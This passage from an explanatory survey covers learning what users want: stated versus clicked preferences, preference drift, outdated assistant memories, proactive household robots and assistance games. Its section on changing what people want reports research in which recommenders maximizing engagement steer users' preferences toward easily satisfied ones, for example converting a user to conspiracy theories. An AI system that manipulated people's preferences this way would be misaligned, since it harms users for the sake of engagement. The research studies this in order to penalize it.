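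The experiment probably shows only part of what ranking by stated preference would do. The researchers had about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had already picked about half of them. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side. But the researchers used people's real answers, and a platform would have to predict most of them because it can't survey everyone about everything. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The study also measured reactions to single tweets, and experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on political polarization.

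### Asking people what they will like

A platform can ask users what they want when their behavior is misleading, but psychologists have reason to doubt that this will help, because people often misjudge how much they will enjoy something. In a well-known study, participants predicted their reaction to an event better from a stranger's report of it than from a description of the event. Recommender systems use the same principle on a large scale when they predict a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes.

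*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's forecasts of their own film ratings with recommender systems' predictions on MovieLens, a noncommercial site where members rate films and receive recommendations. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site's homepage asked members how they thought they would rate films they hadn't seen. Members made 26,020 forecasts. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, they rated the film at least a day later.

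The researchers compared these forecasts with the site's own predictions and with three systems they trained themselves on up to 33 million ratings. One, called matrix factorization, gives each film and each member a numerical taste profile and predicts a high rating when the two profiles match. Another uses the member's ratings of similar films. The third combines all the machine predictions with facts about the film and the member. In the table, a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match with the later ratings, and random guessing would put 50 percent of pairs in the right order.

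| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error (stars) | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined system | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Members predicted their own ratings better than any of the systems did. Adding members' forecasts to the combined system's inputs cut its average squared error by 26 percent, so members evidently knew something that the ratings data lacked. A member may, for example, have disliked the trailer or heard about the film from a friend whose taste she trusts.

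The systems did better at ranking one member's films, which is the main task of a recommender. The trained systems were 5 to 8 percentage points behind the members, but the gap could be chance, since only 77 members had given different ratings to at least two films. The systems also matched the members where they had plenty of data. In one test, some members forecast their ratings of films they had rated at least a month earlier, often years earlier, and had apparently forgotten seeing. The films were mostly old and popular, and the members were among the site's heaviest users. The members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for MovieLens and the two trained systems. The test also shows that forecasts contain information about taste, because a forecast can't influence a rating that already exists.

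The main difficulty is getting people to answer. MovieLens showed the question about 3 million times, and members ignored it 98.8 percent of the time. Only about one in every 5,500 times it was shown did the site get both a forecast and a later rating. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing a member's current forecast with summaries of her earlier forecasts about other films, including similar ones, but the summaries didn't detectably improve accuracy.

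The sample may also favor people's forecasts. Members chose which films to watch, and they later rated 10.2 percent of the films they had expected to give five stars, compared with 0.6 percent of those they had expected to give one. Their forecasts still did better when the researchers reweighted the data to correct for this, but the correction assumes that the recorded facts about films and members explain which films each member rates. The respondents were also film enthusiasts, who may know their own tastes unusually well.

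All the trained systems learned from ratings, which are deliberate judgments. The study therefore compares two ways of using what people say. A system trained only on clicks might have done worse.

### Interest profiles that users can edit

A platform can ask users for less by guessing their interests first and letting them correct the guesses. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words, such as "painting". The system drops any interest supported by fewer than three events in the user's history, then shows the user some of the rest. Users can delete interests or add their own, and their edits override later inferences.

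In one review, 393 users assessed 7,261 displayed interests and rated about 88.5 percent as accurate. Their reasons for rejecting the others show that viewing behavior doesn't reveal whether an interest is personal or lasting. In 41 percent of rejections, the user had viewed the content without being personally interested in it, and in 29 percent the interest had been temporary. Checking a proposed interest against the user's history can't catch the first kind of error, because the user did watch the videos.

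An edit matters only if it changes the feed. On the day users added new interests, Instagram showed them a matching video for an average of 79.6 percent of those interests. Some of these matches would have happened anyway, so the team ran a randomized experiment in which it removed parts of the system one after another. Removing all of them lowered the share of new interests matched the same day by 33.5 percentage points. Of that drop, 13.7 points came from removing the search for relevant videos, 11.1 from no longer reserving places near the top of the feed, and 8.7 from no longer raising the scores of relevant videos.

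Users liked 11.55 percent of videos that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90 percent of other recommendations. The ratio of positive to negative responses they gave through the feedback controls was also more than twice as high for matching videos. Yet they spent 10 percent less time on each matching video and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds. Ranking the feed by likes would therefore have favored these videos, while ranking it by viewing time would have counted against them. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking for this kind of disagreement between measures, since pressing a button is more deliberate than continuing to watch. But the study compared different videos, not randomly assigned feeds, so other differences between the videos could explain the disagreement.

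### Feeds that accept requests

Threads, Meta's text-based social network, lets people write requests such as "more NBA news" or "less politics". *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) explains how the feature uses these requests to change the feed. Suppose someone asks for more analysis of women's basketball and fewer posts that give away scores. A language model splits the request into two things to include and one to exclude. The system matches each to one of a fixed set of labels that Threads uses to describe posts, then combines the labels into a search rule: women's basketball AND analysis AND NOT score spoilers. It can save the rule and apply it to new posts without interpreting the request again.

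The system takes a goal from the user's own words, so it doesn't have to infer one from her clicks. It can still misunderstand her, and a saved mistake would keep bringing unwanted posts, so the designers chose to miss some relevant posts in order to let in few irrelevant ones. In an audit of 296 request-post pairs, human raters agreed with the system on 84 of the 89 posts (94.4 percent) it had judged fully relevant. The system had judged fewer than half of the 176 posts that raters considered relevant to be fully relevant, though the researchers had deliberately included many doubtful cases.

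The 94.4 percent figure is uncertain because two raters gave the same post the same label only 68 percent of the time, and other ways of combining their ratings give 86 to 88 percent.

In the week after their first request, people used Threads 4 to 9 percent more than in the week before, depending on how they made the request. In the two-system model, more frequent visits would be better evidence of benefit than longer ones, because system 2 decides whether to visit. But Wang and colleagues counted every hour with any activity as a session, which mixes the two. They also had no comparison group, and people may write requests when their interest in Threads is already growing. They say a randomized test of whether saved requests give people what they asked for is still to come.

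### The work of steering a feed

People who lack such a feature or don't use it can still steer a feed by choosing what to click. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates the burden this places on them. In his version of the two-system model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and system 1 decides for how long. The program recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement.

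One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose that whenever she accepts one of the singer's songs, she lets the app play ten tracks before choosing again, while a calm piece leads to only four. For the app to gain more from calm music, she has to refuse the singer's songs more than 60 percent of the time, even though she enjoys them and would rather hear them than nothing.

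Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for a better selection later. Shirali proves that steering the program is worthwhile only for users who look further ahead than a critical horizon, which can be long. Other users accept what the program offers, so it in effect steers them. Other listeners also make steering harder, because those who do want the singer influence what the app recommends by default.

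A small inconvenience can help the app learn what a listener wants. Suppose the app adds a button that only records that she pressed it. Someone who wants the singer's songs has no reason to press it, so a press is convincing evidence that a listener who does wants something else. She can send this signal without giving up the music. Shirali shows that this option can shorten the critical horizon considerably.

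His detailed results are for two kinds of content and a program that already knows how each type of user behaves, and he did not test them on people. They do suggest that a written request could be very useful, since one sentence might replace dozens of refusals. But the unanswered questions on MovieLens suggest that most people may not make even a small effort, and those who never do will keep getting a feed based on their clicks.

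### Whether the reflective self should have the last word

Most of this research treats what people say on reflection as what they really want. In the two-system model, the modelers make this assumption by choosing to count only the benefit to system 2, so the two extra items at p = 2/3 are pure loss. If each of those items also gave system 1 half a unit of pleasure, and that pleasure counted, the total benefit would be 1 instead of 0. The user would still quit, because system 2 decides whether to visit, but it would no longer be obvious that quitting was good for her.

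We have good reasons to give people's reflective judgments extra weight. People act on these judgments when they delete an app or keep only small bags of chips in the house. On MovieLens, these judgments also predicted how much people would enjoy a film. This is a stronger test than asking people what they value in general, because their later ratings could have contradicted their judgments.

But reflective answers can also mislead, because people may describe the person they would like to be or say what they think will impress a researcher. Kleinberg and colleagues note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had a lot of practice in a predictable setting. For example, a regular reader may recognize a dull article from its headline more reliably than she could explain what makes an article dull.

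In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each participant put together a news feed for an invented person. Participants found these feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximize engagement, and the feeds also contained more reliable sources. Participants mixed accuracy and variety with entertainment and relevance, and considered the invented person's social relationships, rather than simply choosing the most trustworthy posts.

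The researchers used an invented person to discourage participants from making themselves look good, but people may choose more worthy reading for someone else than they would want for themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one.

A gap between the interests people select and what they read does not prove that a recommender has failed. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of records from a news app, including 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The topics people had selected matched what they read better than chance, but covered only part of it. Breaking news could explain some of the difference, since people can't select an event such as an earthquake as an interest before it happens. People also reached many articles through headlines, search and notifications, so a designer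 would often be wrong to blame the recommender for everything they read. On days when the app had recorded a list of recommendations for a user, only 11.3 percent of the articles that user opened were on the list, compared with 9.1 percent expected by chance.

The Twitter experiment raises a different problem, because readers who asked for fewer tweets from the other political side may really have wanted fewer. People who object to the resulting feed are appealing to the interests of others, or of democracy, so a better estimate of what the reader wants would not settle their objection. The tie-breaking rule worked because the researchers added a goal that was not the reader's own.

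In practice, platforms can use both clicks and survey answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many companies already predict how users would answer survey questions and use those predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make people more likely to keep using a platform, as the two-system model predicts. Platforms still rank mainly by engagement, partly because clicks are much more plentiful than answers and partly because advertising revenue depends on the time people spend.

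## When users change

Suppose a household assistant watches a woman make coffee on 200 mornings in a row, then tea on the next 20. At least three kinds of drift could explain the change, and all three would leave the same record of what she drank. If the coffee machine broke, her circumstances changed but her goal didn't, and the assistant should arrange a repair. If she has gone off coffee, her goal changed, and the assistant should put out the tea. If she drinks whatever is at hand and the assistant has been leaving tea bags beside the kettle, the assistant caused the change and should probably stop leaving them there.

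### How fast to forget

Suppose a user drinks coffee for 200 mornings and then switches to tea. After 20 mornings of tea, a habit predictor that counts every morning equally still gives coffee a probability of 200/220, or 91 percent. That probability falls to 50 percent only after 200 mornings of tea. The usual remedy is to give recent mornings more weight. With a half-life of ten days, a morning counts half as much as one ten days later. Coffee's probability then falls to 50 percent after ten mornings of tea and to 25 percent after 20.

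Faster forgetting can make the system overreact to temporary changes. If a coffee drinker has tea for three mornings because she has a cold, a ten-day half-life leaves coffee at a reasonable 81 percent, but a one-day half-life cuts it to 13 percent.

Goal inference has the same problem. Suppose the assistant considers two goals, coffee and tea, and assumes that she picks the drink she wants 88.1 percent of the time. Each morning multiplies the odds in favor of the drink she picks by 0.881/0.119, or about 7.4. If the assistant also assumes that her goal never changes, it needs as many mornings of tea as it has seen of coffee before it considers the two equally likely. After 20 mornings of tea, it is still almost certain that she wants coffee, so it is even more wrong than the simple count.

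The assistant can instead allow a 1 percent chance each day that her goal has switched. Before each morning's evidence, it updates its belief b that she wants tea to

0.99b + 0.01(1 − b).

However long she has drunk coffee, the assistant now starts each day with at least a 1 percent estimated probability that she prefers tea. That probability rises to 8 percent after one morning of tea, 42 percent after two and 84 percent after three. If the first tea was a slip and she returns to coffee, it drops back to about 1 percent. If the assistant instead assumed a 10 percent daily chance that her preference changes, a single cup of tea would raise the probability to 49 percent, so the assistant would overreact to slips.

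How quickly a habit-prediction or goal-inference system adapts depends mostly on how often its designer expects people to change. Goal inference has a clearer advantage when the assistant has information about a change in circumstances. If it has a report that a user's coffee machine is broken, it can look for another way to get her coffee on the first morning.

Data on how often preferences change are scarce. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do and rated six preferences it might affect, once before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those ratings might have changed without the event.

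An assistant could use such a figure to adjust its expectations when it hears of a major event. If it raised its estimate of the chance of a switch from 1 percent to 17.5 percent that day, seeing the user drink one cup of tea would make it 61 percent confident that the user had switched to tea. But most events in the survey did not produce this pattern of change, so an assistant that discarded everything it knew about the user after each one would usually be wrong.

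### Assistants with outdated memories

Many assistants built on language models keep notes about their users or search old conversations. A single remark on another subject may be the only evidence that a note is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the same user mentions breaking a leg while playing basketball. The user still needs to get to work, but an assistant planning the trip should no longer suggest the bike.

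The researchers built 400 scenarios of this kind and hid the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones. They then asked three questions about each scenario. The first was direct, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second was a request that presupposed the old fact, such as one for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was a request for a commute plan that mentioned neither cycling nor the injury. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

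| System | Direct question | Outdated premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

LightMem, an existing memory system, often found the new information but failed to use it. On questions with an outdated premise, its answers were wrong 99 percent of the time even when it had retrieved the evidence of the change. It had stored the old and new facts side by side and rarely marked the old one as needing an update.

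Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that checks old notes whenever a new one arrives. It also checks notes on other subjects, so news of a broken leg can lead it to retire a note about cycling. This greatly improved its answers to the first two kinds of question, but it still failed more than half the ordinary requests, which are closest to everyday use.

Some of the benchmark's expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The expected answer is that the user has moved, but the user could be on vacation.

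*HorizonBench* tests whether an assistant can adapt when a user's preferences change. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, though she never says so. The assistant receives six months of simulated conversation and picks one of five replies to her next question. For many of the changed preferences in the benchmark, one of the wrong replies suits the user's old preference.

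The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 percent of the time. When models were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent if errors were evenly spread. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects are consistent but small. Most of the difficulty comes from how the questions were selected, since Li and colleagues kept only those that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

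A follow-up test gives stronger evidence that the models fail to update. For 200 questions, the researchers removed every conversation except the relevant ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 27 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 58 percent, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models evidently used a new preference better when the user stated it than when they had to infer it from an event. People found this inference easier. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, at least two of three annotators chose the intended new preference for 52 of 60 questions.

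Searching the history for relevant passages made the models less accurate, because a conversation about an event that changes a preference can leave out the preference itself. Someone announcing a promotion, for example, doesn't mention how she likes to discuss philosophy. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the event less often than a random draw would have. Rewriting memories may work better than searching them. In one case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a user's food preferences drifted over 20 tasks, and a summary that a language model kept up to date scored higher than a search for similar old records.

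### Asking before and correcting after

An assistant could ask the user what she wants, but it has to know when to ask. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of learning from simulated users. One agent asked a question when its memory didn't settle what the user wanted, such as which drink to fetch. Another acted first and let the user correct it. A third did both. Halfway through, the researchers changed the users' preferences and gave the agents a new round of training. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly from memory before and after the change.

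| Agent | Household: before | Household: after | Shopping: before | Shopping: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks beforehand | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Accepts corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that asked questions only beforehand ended up doing worse than one with no memory. Its notes made it confident, so it stopped asking. In the shopping tasks, asking beforehand still worked much better than having no memory, though not as well as accepting corrections. The cooking assistant BALI, which asks when it is uncertain about the dish, could fail the way the household agent did if a cook's tastes changed.

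Liang and colleagues also proved a simple version of the result. If a user's preferences change K times and the agent is never uncertain, an agent that updates after its first mistake makes about K mistakes in total. Without corrections, the number of mistakes can keep growing with the number of tasks. The proof and the experiments both rely on users who report errors, but some users may not, such as someone who receives the wrong drink and drinks it anyway.

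### Robots that disturb the routine

An assistant's actions can themselves cause drift in the user's behavior. Patel and Chernova tested how much this matters with two household robot systems, *SLaTe-PRO*, from *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (2023), and the later STREAK. Both predict which objects a person will move next and then move them. Earlier studies had scored such predictions against recordings, in which the person behaves the same way whatever the robot does.

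Patel and Chernova instead tested the robots in a closed loop, using several weeks of simulated routines from three households, based on patterns collected from people online. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. When the robot moved an object unexpectedly, the model was given the day's events and the user's plans for the next two hours, and chose whether to leave the object there, put it back or carry it to where the user needed it. The robots retrained every five days on everything that had happened, including the results of their own actions.

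In this setting, a robot succeeds when it spares the user an action, raises a false alarm when the user has to undo or correct its action, and misses when the user does the job unaided. The F1 score combines the three:

F1 = 2 × successes / (2 × successes + false alarms + misses).

A perfect robot would score 1. In the table, "actions saved" subtracts the extra actions needed to undo the robot's mistakes, and "actions disturbed" counts planned actions the user had to change because an object was in the wrong place. Both are percentages of the actions the user would have taken alone.

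| Robot | F1 on recordings | F1 with adapting user | Actions saved | Actions disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | n/a | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP | n/a | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Robot that knows the future | n/a | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% |

STREAK scored best on recordings but worst with a user who reacted. With STREAK's help, the user took about 260 actions for every 100 they would have taken alone. Even a robot that knew the future saved less than half the work, because people often move several objects in quick succession.

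How far performance fell depended on the simulated user. Patel and Chernova also tried a scripted user who fetched objects from wherever they were and never deliberately undid the robot's moves. With this user, STREAK saved 20.3 percent of actions and SLaTe-PRO saved 16.6 percent. Both systems' F1 scores were still less than half of their scores on recordings, so the tests with both simulated users show that results on recordings overstated how well the robots would do.

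Patel and Chernova propose GAP, which uses a language model to group logged object moves into goals, such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". For each goal, GAP records which moves the person usually makes, in what order and when. It infers the person's current goals from their latest actions, and a neural network trained on their history predicts the next goals. GAP then chooses moves that serve the current or predicted goals. With the adapting user, about a quarter of its moves prepared for future goals. Of these, 53 percent were correct, compared with 62 percent of moves for current goals.

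Grouping actions into goals could plausibly make a robot more stable. If the robot puts out the bowl, the person's sequence of actions changes, but she is still making breakfast. GAP can mark that step as done and continue. A predictor that relies on the usual sequence may make errors on an unfamiliar one, and those errors can then compound.

However, the experiment doesn't show that goals caused the difference. GAP also learns how early to act and which placements the user accepts, and it avoids repeating a move the user has just rejected. It gives recent data more weight, and chooses how much by checking which setting best predicts the newest observations. No test removed only the grouping into goals, and SLaTe-PRO might have done much better with GAP's timing rules and memory for rejections.

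Little of GAP's lead comes from the other robots' mistakes spoiling the data they learned from, according to a test in the appendices. The researchers had each robot watch the scripted user without acting until the last five days. GAP then saved 36.1 percent of actions and SLaTe-PRO saved 24.2 percent, a lead of 11.9 points, compared with 14.2 when the robots acted throughout. STREAK saved only 0.4 percent, less than in the main test.

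Filtering out the robot moves that users had rejected did not help either. It reduced saved actions by 14.3 points with the scripted user. The researchers suggest that a robot trained on the filtered data is exposed to too little of the disorder it will meet in use.

All of these results come from three simulated households. GAP was tested at the confidence threshold that gave it the best F1 score, so it may look slightly better than it would in a new home. The simulated user could change how to complete a task but couldn't adopt new goals. Patel and Chernova describe someone who always makes a quick breakfast of eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she may find time to make an omelet. Their test can't represent a goal that changes because the robot's help was good.

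*Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests another routine predictor on recordings with added disturbances, such as pets and toddlers moving things. The test measures how well a robot copes with changes in its surroundings, but not how well it copes with a person's reactions to it. A study with real users is still to come.

### Changing what people want

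An assistant's influence on the user's goals is harder to detect than a misplaced bowl. Suppose the woman comes to like the tea the assistant sets out. She drinks it every morning, never corrects the assistant and says she is satisfied. The assistant's estimate that she wants tea is now correct, so faster forgetting and better feedback won't reveal a problem. GAP's record of accepted placements has a similar weakness, since a user may accept a placement because she likes it or because she can't be bothered to object.

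A system can benefit from such influence even if no one designed it to manipulate people. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, and a program that maximizes long-term engagement may learn to steer people toward them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Users gradually adopted preferences that suited the content they expected to see. The simulation made users' choices more predictable near two points on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users there.

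The researchers then scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those users had at that moment, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. They call preference change under random recommendations "natural".

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
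| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for influence | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned for the long term scored best by users' current preferences, which engagement measures. But it had moved most users to one region of the circle, and the items it led them to choose had slightly negative value by their original preferences. Maximizing immediate engagement had the same effect, but weaker.

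The third recommender was also rewarded for content that users would have liked under their starting and "natural" preferences. It did best on those two measures, which is unsurprising because it was trained on them, but it achieved about 30 percent less engagement than the unrestricted long-term recommender.

A company can't observe its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and forecast how a new recommender would change them. The penalized recommender scored higher than the unpenalized one under both the model's forecasts and the true preferences. Like other such models, this one assumes a rule linking preferences to choices, here noisy rationality, and its inferences can be wrong if people don't choose that way. The researchers also chose a setting where a recommender would benefit from influencing users' preferences, and they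 don't claim to have measured how often real platforms do so.

Using a random feed as the baseline is also open to question, because it is only a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. And people often want their tastes to develop, so a music service that kept listeners close to their starting preferences would fail anyone who hoped to learn about jazz.

### Which version of the person to serve

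Even an assistant that could observe a user's preferences perfectly would have to choose how to respond when they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant could respect her earlier judgment or her present one.

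The paper represents each version of a person by a different reward function. One natural objective is to add up how the person rates each moment at the time:

Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Here θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t, and R_θₜ is the value someone in that state places on the system's action aₜ and the resulting move from situation sₜ to sₜ₊₁. Recommenders that maximize total engagement over time approximately optimize this objective.

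Scoring each outcome by what the user wants at the time can reward a system for changing the user. For example, Bob initially hates conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees scores −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. The total is zero after two theories and positive from the third onward, so a system that maximizes the total and plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

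Using only the person's initial preferences avoids that incentive but creates others. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one, even if he later begins to doubt. It may also make someone miserable for the sake of an old ambition. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there.

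Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| What the system aims for | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfy the person as they are at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| Satisfy the person as they were at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
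| Satisfy the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
| Satisfy them at each moment without altering how they change | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Satisfy them at the next step only | Makes the system less capable and can still reward influence |
| Satisfy one version chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it |
| Act only if no version is worse off than without the system | May allow nothing at all |

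Shortening the system's planning horizon is an unreliable fix. It removes influence that takes many steps or brings rewards slowly, such as Bob's conversion. But clickbait brings rewards immediately and reduces users' trust in the platform only later, so a system that plans further ahead is more likely to avoid it.

The last objective in the table is the most cautious, because it permits influence only when every version of the person would accept the result. In Bob's case, no action meets this condition. The paper argues that this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system. But a ban on all contested influence would also rule out some good tutors and therapists, whose purpose is partly to change people.

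Suppose Bob is recovering from an injury and hates his first physiotherapy session, but later comes to value the sessions. His ratings could match those in the conspiracy example exactly, yet many people would want the assistant to encourage him. A designer has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, and can't settle that by forecasting Bob's behavior or correctly estimating his current goal.

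## Assistance games

It is often reasonable to treat what a person wants as fixed during a single task. The assistant's problem then has a standard mathematical form called an assistance game. The person and the assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but at first only the person knows what that reward depends on.

### The rules

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game as follows. Before play begins, parameters θ, which encode what the person wants, are drawn at random. The person sees θ, but the assistant is given only the probability of each possible value. At each step t, both players see the situation sₜ. The person takes an action hₜ, the assistant takes an action aₜ, and both receive the reward R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ).

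The person's policy π_H can depend on θ, while the assistant's policy π_A can depend only on what it has observed. The pair's score is their joint return,

J(π_H, π_A) = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ)],

where E is the average over everything left to chance and γ is the discount rate. The assistant's best response to a particular person is the policy that makes J as large as possible, given how she behaves.

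The robot in an assistance game shares its owner's reward without having to share the owner's tastes. It earns reward when the owner gets coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that instead adopted its owner's inferred reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself.

Finding a best response is a problem of planning under uncertainty. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one decision maker can't see part of the situation, here θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved that the best pair of policies depends only on the current situation and the assistant's belief about θ. Inverse planning computes the same kind of belief. The game adds a rule for acting on that belief, and the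 rule accounts for how the belief will change as the person does more.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies a version of the assistance game in which the person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant may choose to do nothing. The person follows a fixed policy for each goal. The policy doesn't have to be a good one, so a habit predictor can serve as the model of the person. The paper's assistants substantially reduced people's work in two computer games and in finding folders on a desktop computer.

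### Why asking and waiting pay off

Suppose the man with the walking frame is equally likely to want tea or the garden. As before, putting the kettle on at once saves him four minutes if he wants tea and loses him six if he doesn't, so on average it loses him a minute. If the robot asks first and he takes half a minute to answer, he saves an average of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 minutes. Once the robot is about 92 percent sure that he wants tea, asking takes more time than it would save on average by preventing mistakes, so the robot should put the kettle on without asking.

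The robot could also wait until he reaches the fork in the corridor. With β = 2, a turn toward the kitchen raises the probability it assigns to tea to 0.88. If starting the kettle then saves only three minutes, waiting gains 0.96 minutes on average. If answering a question would take him more than about a minute, waiting is better than asking. Hindsight optimization leaves out this part of the calculation.

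A policy trained to copy the man's own actions would never ask what he wants, because he never needs to ask that question. It would also tend to duplicate his work. If it predicts that he will fill the kettle, it fills the kettle, even when it could save more time by fetching the milk while he does that. A policy trained to copy a human helper could learn to ask questions and divide the work, but it would depend on the helper's judgment about when to do so.

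### People who act to be understood

The person has a reason to change her behavior too. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and she considers only her own items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

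Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person demonstrating a task pursues her own reward efficiently, which a good teacher doesn't always do. In an experiment on a grid with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, a simulated person steered a robot for half the time, and the robot then acted alone on the reward function it had inferred. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to be informative than after efficient ones. In one case, the efficient path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the informative path visited both good spots.

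*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to solve assistance games that takes exponentially less computation and no longer requires the person to be rational. Teaching also appeared in the solutions to larger problems.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a case where ordinary inverse planning leaves the person unable to get what she wants. She and a robot are building one of two shapes and have one block each left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If she places hers at the side, the robot's belief in A rises from b to at most

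2b / (1 + b),

because someone building B would make the same move half the time. If b starts at 0.2, it rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, which also completes B. Whenever b starts below one third, she has no way to get shape A, however rational the robot thinks she is.

To fix this, the robot can assume that the person anticipates its inference. Someone who wants B has a slight reason to start on top, since that move is less likely to mislead the robot. A side block then points to A, and the probability the robot assigns to A approaches 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best strategy whenever each goal has its own signal and the person loses no reward by signaling. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions.

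Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proof assumes an almost perfectly rational person, and they checked it by computation, without human participants. Their robot can do worse than the ordinary one with people who ignore the robot. Suppose 80 percent of these people want B and half of those start at the side. The new robot then builds the wrong shape for 40 percent of the whole group, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot is still more responsive to what people do. A user who learns how it works can always get the shape she wants.

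### An assistant that builds houses

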